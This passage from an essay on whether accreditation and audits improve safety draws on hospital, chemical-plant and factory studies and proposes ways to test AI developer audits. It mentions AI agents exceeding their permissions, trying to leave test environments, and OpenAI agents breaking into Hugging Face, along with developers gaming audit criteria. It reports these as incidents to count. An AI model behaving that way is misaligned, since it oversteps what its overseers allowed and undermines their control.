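| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Below 0.001 |

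Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. This conclusion depends on their threshold for statistical significance. They had four main comparisons, so they sensibly guarded against chance findings by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by four. The p-value for the difference in mortality was 0.03, above the resulting threshold of 0.0125. But a difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients with these conditions, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

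Selection bias should have made accreditation look more effective than it is. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to be accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest American accreditor, and that people assume they get better results. "What you find is that it doesn't have a big effect," he said (Advisory Board, 2018).

The study's main limitation for assessing AI developers is that every hospital in it had inspectors of some kind. It tests whether private accreditation does better than government inspection, so it can't show what would happen without any inspection, which was the situation of most AI developers until recently.

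The choice of accreditor seems to make little difference. Lam and colleagues found similar death and readmission rates at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared the Joint Commission with one rival on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference on one, deaths from heart failure. If the two groups of hospitals performed equally well and the outcomes were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5 per cent level would be $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71 per cent.

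Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that Lam and colleagues had measured the wrong things. He argued that accreditation can't improve every aspect of care, so researchers should look at the outcomes it is meant to improve. He cited a count of about 170 studies, of which 79 per cent were favourable and 2 per cent negative. His objection is reasonable, but researchers who look only at what the accreditor asks for would be measuring compliance with procedures, such as keeping handwashing records, rather than patient outcomes.

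*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a study by Joint Commission staff and a university colleague, found that hospitals accredited by the Commission were more likely than unaccredited ones to perform well on 13 of 16 measures. The measures recorded whether staff gave recommended care, not how patients fared, and the Joint Commission collects such data itself.

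Reviews of the whole literature are slightly more favourable to accreditation than Lam and colleagues' findings. Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies. Of the 20 fair- or good-quality studies of clinical outcomes, 15 reported a benefit and five found no effect. Studies consistently found shorter hospital stays, but their results on deaths conflicted. Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers' listed affiliations include Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation board. Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, reviewed 33 reviews and concluded that the effects of accreditation are still poorly understood. Fourteen of those reviews included the same randomised trial, so the number of reviews exaggerates the amount of evidence.

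Some of the favourable results come from South Korea. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that fewer patients died of heart attacks and strokes after their hospitals gained accreditation. Comparing the same hospitals before and after accreditation removes many differences between hospitals, but deaths may have fallen because treatment was improving everywhere. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* also found somewhat fewer deaths from heart attacks at accredited hospitals, but no benefit for readmissions or length of stay.

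Mexico's results were much worse. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, followed the country's public hospitals from 2000 to 2017, by which time 542 of 962 had accreditation. They estimated that accreditation added 1.28 deaths per 1,000 discharges at health ministry hospitals. The raw death rate at accredited ministry hospitals fell from 14.2 per 1,000 to 13.2 after accreditation. But deaths there had already been falling faster than elsewhere, and the estimate assumes that this would have continued without accreditation. The study is therefore better evidence that accreditation failed to help than that it caused deaths.

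Gutiérrez and colleagues also describe how a hospital could pass accreditation without improving. Some hospitals may have met the criteria by sharing equipment and staff with each other. State officials had a strong reason to want hospitals to pass, because accreditation gave the states access to insurance money, but a hospital might get none of that money. An AI developer could similarly lend its best security engineers to whichever team the auditor was about to visit.

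Inspections may also change behaviour only while the inspectors are there. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission visited without warning. Of the patients admitted during those visits, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but selection is an unlikely explanation because patients don't choose when to be admitted based on inspections. Staff probably took a little more care while the inspectors were there.

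### Chemical plants

Pollution is easier to study than hospital care because American factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals every year since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare plants inside a scheme with plants outside it, using data collected independently of the scheme.

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets, assessed themselves each year and didn't need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

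King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit:

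$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit} \qquad\qquad \text{relative emissions}_{it} = E_{it} - E^{*}_{it}$$

Here $e_{cit}$ is the amount of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released in year $t$, $w_c$ is the chemical's toxicity weight, and $E^{*}_{it}$ is the normal level. A plant with a positive result was dirtier than comparable plants.

Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, the opposite of the selection in American hospitals. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms gain most from sharing the industry's good reputation. They found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since modernised the programme and added mandatory security rules with outside verification. Those changes don't alter the findings about the original version, though they suggest that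 the industry recognised what was missing.

Planning rules backed by law did better. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, which is the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer described. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such rules. Plants under the rules cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Because the states imposed the rules, selection is less of a problem than in a voluntary scheme, where firms choose whether to join. But the plants reported their own releases, so some of the reported reduction may not have happened.

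ISO 14001 is probably the closest precedent for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that some AI companies now hold. It requires an environmental management system and outside audits, but sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after accounting for each plant's earlier emissions and legal compliance, and for the kinds of plant that choose to join. The paper called the standard's "sword" weak because it relied on outside audits, without public disclosure of the results or strong penalties.

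Rewards can also work. More than 1,200 firms joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, promising to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that pollution fell and that firms joined partly because they expected less scrutiny from regulators. An AI regulator could offer accredited developers a similar bargain, but this would be dangerous for risks whose results nobody can see, since the regulator wouldn't know whether it was getting anything in return.

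### The Good Pharma Scorecard

The scorecard that grew out of Jennifer Miller's proposal provides a more direct test of whether rating companies changes what they do. In the pilot, reported in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices* (2019), Miller, Ross and colleagues rated large drug companies on whether they shared data from trials of newly approved medicines, showed them their scores, and gave them 30 days to improve before publication. The share of companies that fully met the data-sharing standard rose from 25 to 33 per cent.

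NRI Digital, a trade publisher, reported that half of the lowest-scoring companies improved their practices or policies within the 30 days. It gave a median score of 63 per cent before the changes and an average of 80 per cent after them. A median and an average aren't directly comparable, so the improvement may have been larger or smaller than 17 points. An opinion piece on the BMJ website describes two of the changes. AstraZeneca promised to publish how many requests for data it received and what it did with them, and Novartis set deadlines for sharing data.

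The pilot is good evidence that companies respond to a rating when they can improve it with little effort. There was no control group, but it would be a strange coincidence if so many companies had planned to rewrite their policies in the same month. The pilot can't show whether outside scientists then got more data or patients got better treatment, because the rating measured mostly promises, which a company can write in a month. An organization that rates AI developers could easily repeat the experiment by sending them their draft scores, but it should check a year later what the developers have done about the promises they made to raise those scores.

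### A factory that passed

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many couldn't escape because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued it based on a local firm's inspection.

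In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson. No safety auditor could have predicted that, and someone judging the factory only by the result might excuse the owners because they were victims of a crime. Judging the procedure gives a clearer verdict, because a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts, and foreign buyers had taken the certificate as assurance that somebody had checked.

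A single disaster can't show how often audits fail. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories to find out which audits report more violations. Auditors reported fewer when they had visited the same factory before, when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit. Some of the factories with few reported violations may have been better, but there is no obvious reason why a factory would be safer because the supplier paid for the audit.

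An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat removes most of that doubt. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid it from a central fund, repeated some of its measurements and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields that better verification can improve results, although the auditors had a definite quantity to measure.

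### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who checked | Why members might take it seriously | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The firms themselves | Embarrassment in front of other members | No faster improvement |
| Mexican hospital accreditation | Evaluators from the health ministry | Access to insurance money for the state | No general improvement, and possibly more deaths |
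| American hospital accreditation | Private accreditors | An easy route to Medicare payments | Little difference from state inspection |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Customers and reputation | Larger falls in emissions |
| State planning rules | State regulators | A legal duty | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| 33/50 programme | The federal regulator, from reported releases | Hope of lighter scrutiny | Pollution fell |
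| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Randomly assigned auditors, with repeat tests | A regulator that could penalise the plant | Truer reports and less pollution |

A comparison of seven schemes from different industries and decades can't prove which feature matters. But Responsible Care, which relied on self-assessment, did worse than ISO 14001, which used outside auditors, even though both let firms choose their own targets. Responsible Care's members also had to publish their pollution figures, so publication alone was not enough. Their code didn't require them to reduce pollution by any particular amount.

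Mexico's experience is a warning against relying on penalties and rewards alone. If money depends on passing, and borrowing equipment is easier than buying it, people will borrow it. An AI scheme therefore needs good inspectors before large customers or insurers make accreditation a condition of doing business. It should also set a numerical target in each developer's plan where possible. A promise to halve the number of times agents exceed their permissions, with an outsider checking the count, is much more useful than a promise to "strengthen agent monitoring".

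### Why nine grades can't settle it

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI safety grades predict later incidents. An obvious first study, comparing the grades of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index with their incidents over the following year, would almost certainly be inconclusive.

With nine companies, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be impressive for a safety rating, the study would have only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of companies needed for an 80 per cent chance is roughly:

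$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.5}{1-0.5}}\right)^{2} + 3 \approx 29$$

There are fewer than 29 frontier developers. The companies with the best grades also have some of the most capable and widely used models, so they have more opportunities to cause harm. OpenAI came second in the index, and its agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks of the institute's cutoff date for evidence. This case reflects badly on the index but doesn't refute it, because a developer with good procedures can still have a bad outcome.

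Differences in reporting make the comparison even less reliable. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year, and finds and discloses 80 per cent of them. Another has 30 and discloses 20 per cent. The public sees eight incidents at the first company and six at the second, so the safer company looks worse. If graders also reward openness, companies with better grades could report more incidents even when the grades are accurate.

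Researchers can partly correct for this by having someone else search independently for the same incidents. Say a company has logged 40 cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions. Outside reviewers then search a random sample of activity from the period and systems the company searched. They find 20 cases, 16 of which are already in the company's log. The company seems to catch about 80 per cent, so the real total is probably around $40 \div 0.8 = 50$. This estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same well-hidden cases, but it is much better than comparing companies by what they chose to announce.

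### A feasible test for AI

A better study would examine releases instead of companies. Before each major release, assessors would score the procedures the developer followed for that model, such as how long testers had and whether the committee saw their worst results. They would date and lock the scores and scoring rules, then give them to a separate team. That team would name the outcomes it would count before any had occurred.

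| Outcome | How to count it | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Cases per million tasks | Outside reviewers, from a random sample of logs |
| Safeguards that fail | Successful attacks in a fixed number of hours | A testing team that the developer didn't choose |
| Incidents that outsiders discover first | Cases in the year after release | Researchers, using reports from victims, the press and regulators |
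| Serious incidents | Cases per year, adjusted for how much people use the model | State agencies that receive the reports |

None of these should contribute to the procedural score. The people counting them also shouldn't know the scores, since someone who knows that a release scored badly may look harder for problems.

The study would have to count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its test environment. Suppose releases with good scores have half as many incidents as releases with bad scores over the same amount of use. Researchers would need about 73 incidents in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Serious incidents are too rare to reach that number, but near misses are much more common, judging by the flags that OpenAI's monitors raised in its simulated coding tasks. The drawback of counting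 near misses is that a procedure might prevent many small failures but not a catastrophic one.

Counting releases gives a bigger sample, but not as big as it looks. If nine companies each made six major releases a year, two years would yield 108. Releases from one company share staff, methods and flaws, so they aren't 108 separate pieces of evidence. With $n$ releases, $m$ from each company, and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes at the same company, the sample is worth about:

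$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{108}{1 + 11 \times 0.3} \approx 25$$

The 0.3 is a guess. If it is correct, a third year of releases would raise the total only to about 27, because more data from the same nine companies adds little when comparing them.

A better test is to compare each company's carefully reviewed releases with its rushed ones and see which caused fewer problems. This removes differences between companies in size, reputation and openness that stay the same from one release to the next. But a sensible company reviews its most dangerous models most carefully, so careful review could appear to cause incidents.

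Random selection would solve this. Auditors are scarce and can't examine every release in depth, so a scheme could give all releases their normal review and choose at random which ones also get a deeper audit. No developer would have to drop a safeguard for the experiment, and the scheme could automatically give the most dangerous models the deeper audit and exclude them from the comparison. If a company applied what it learned from one audit to its other releases, the study would underestimate the benefit of deeper audits.

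Researchers should also check whether developers are tailoring their practices to the assessment criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and researchers can test whether this protection works by scoring each release on a few criteria that the developer hasn't seen. If scores on the published criteria rise each year and scores on the hidden ones don't, developers are gaming the published criteria.

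The team should say in advance what results would count against the scheme. For example, if releases in the top third had as many near misses per million tasks as those in the bottom third, the accreditor would have to change its criteria or stop claiming that they predict safety. Companies have little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass them, but insurers would have an obvious use for the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, investors and insurers could help fund public analysis of how good audits and auditors are.

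The best time to start collecting figures would be early 2027, because without a year of figures from before the Illinois audits begin, nobody will be able to tell whether the audits changed anything.
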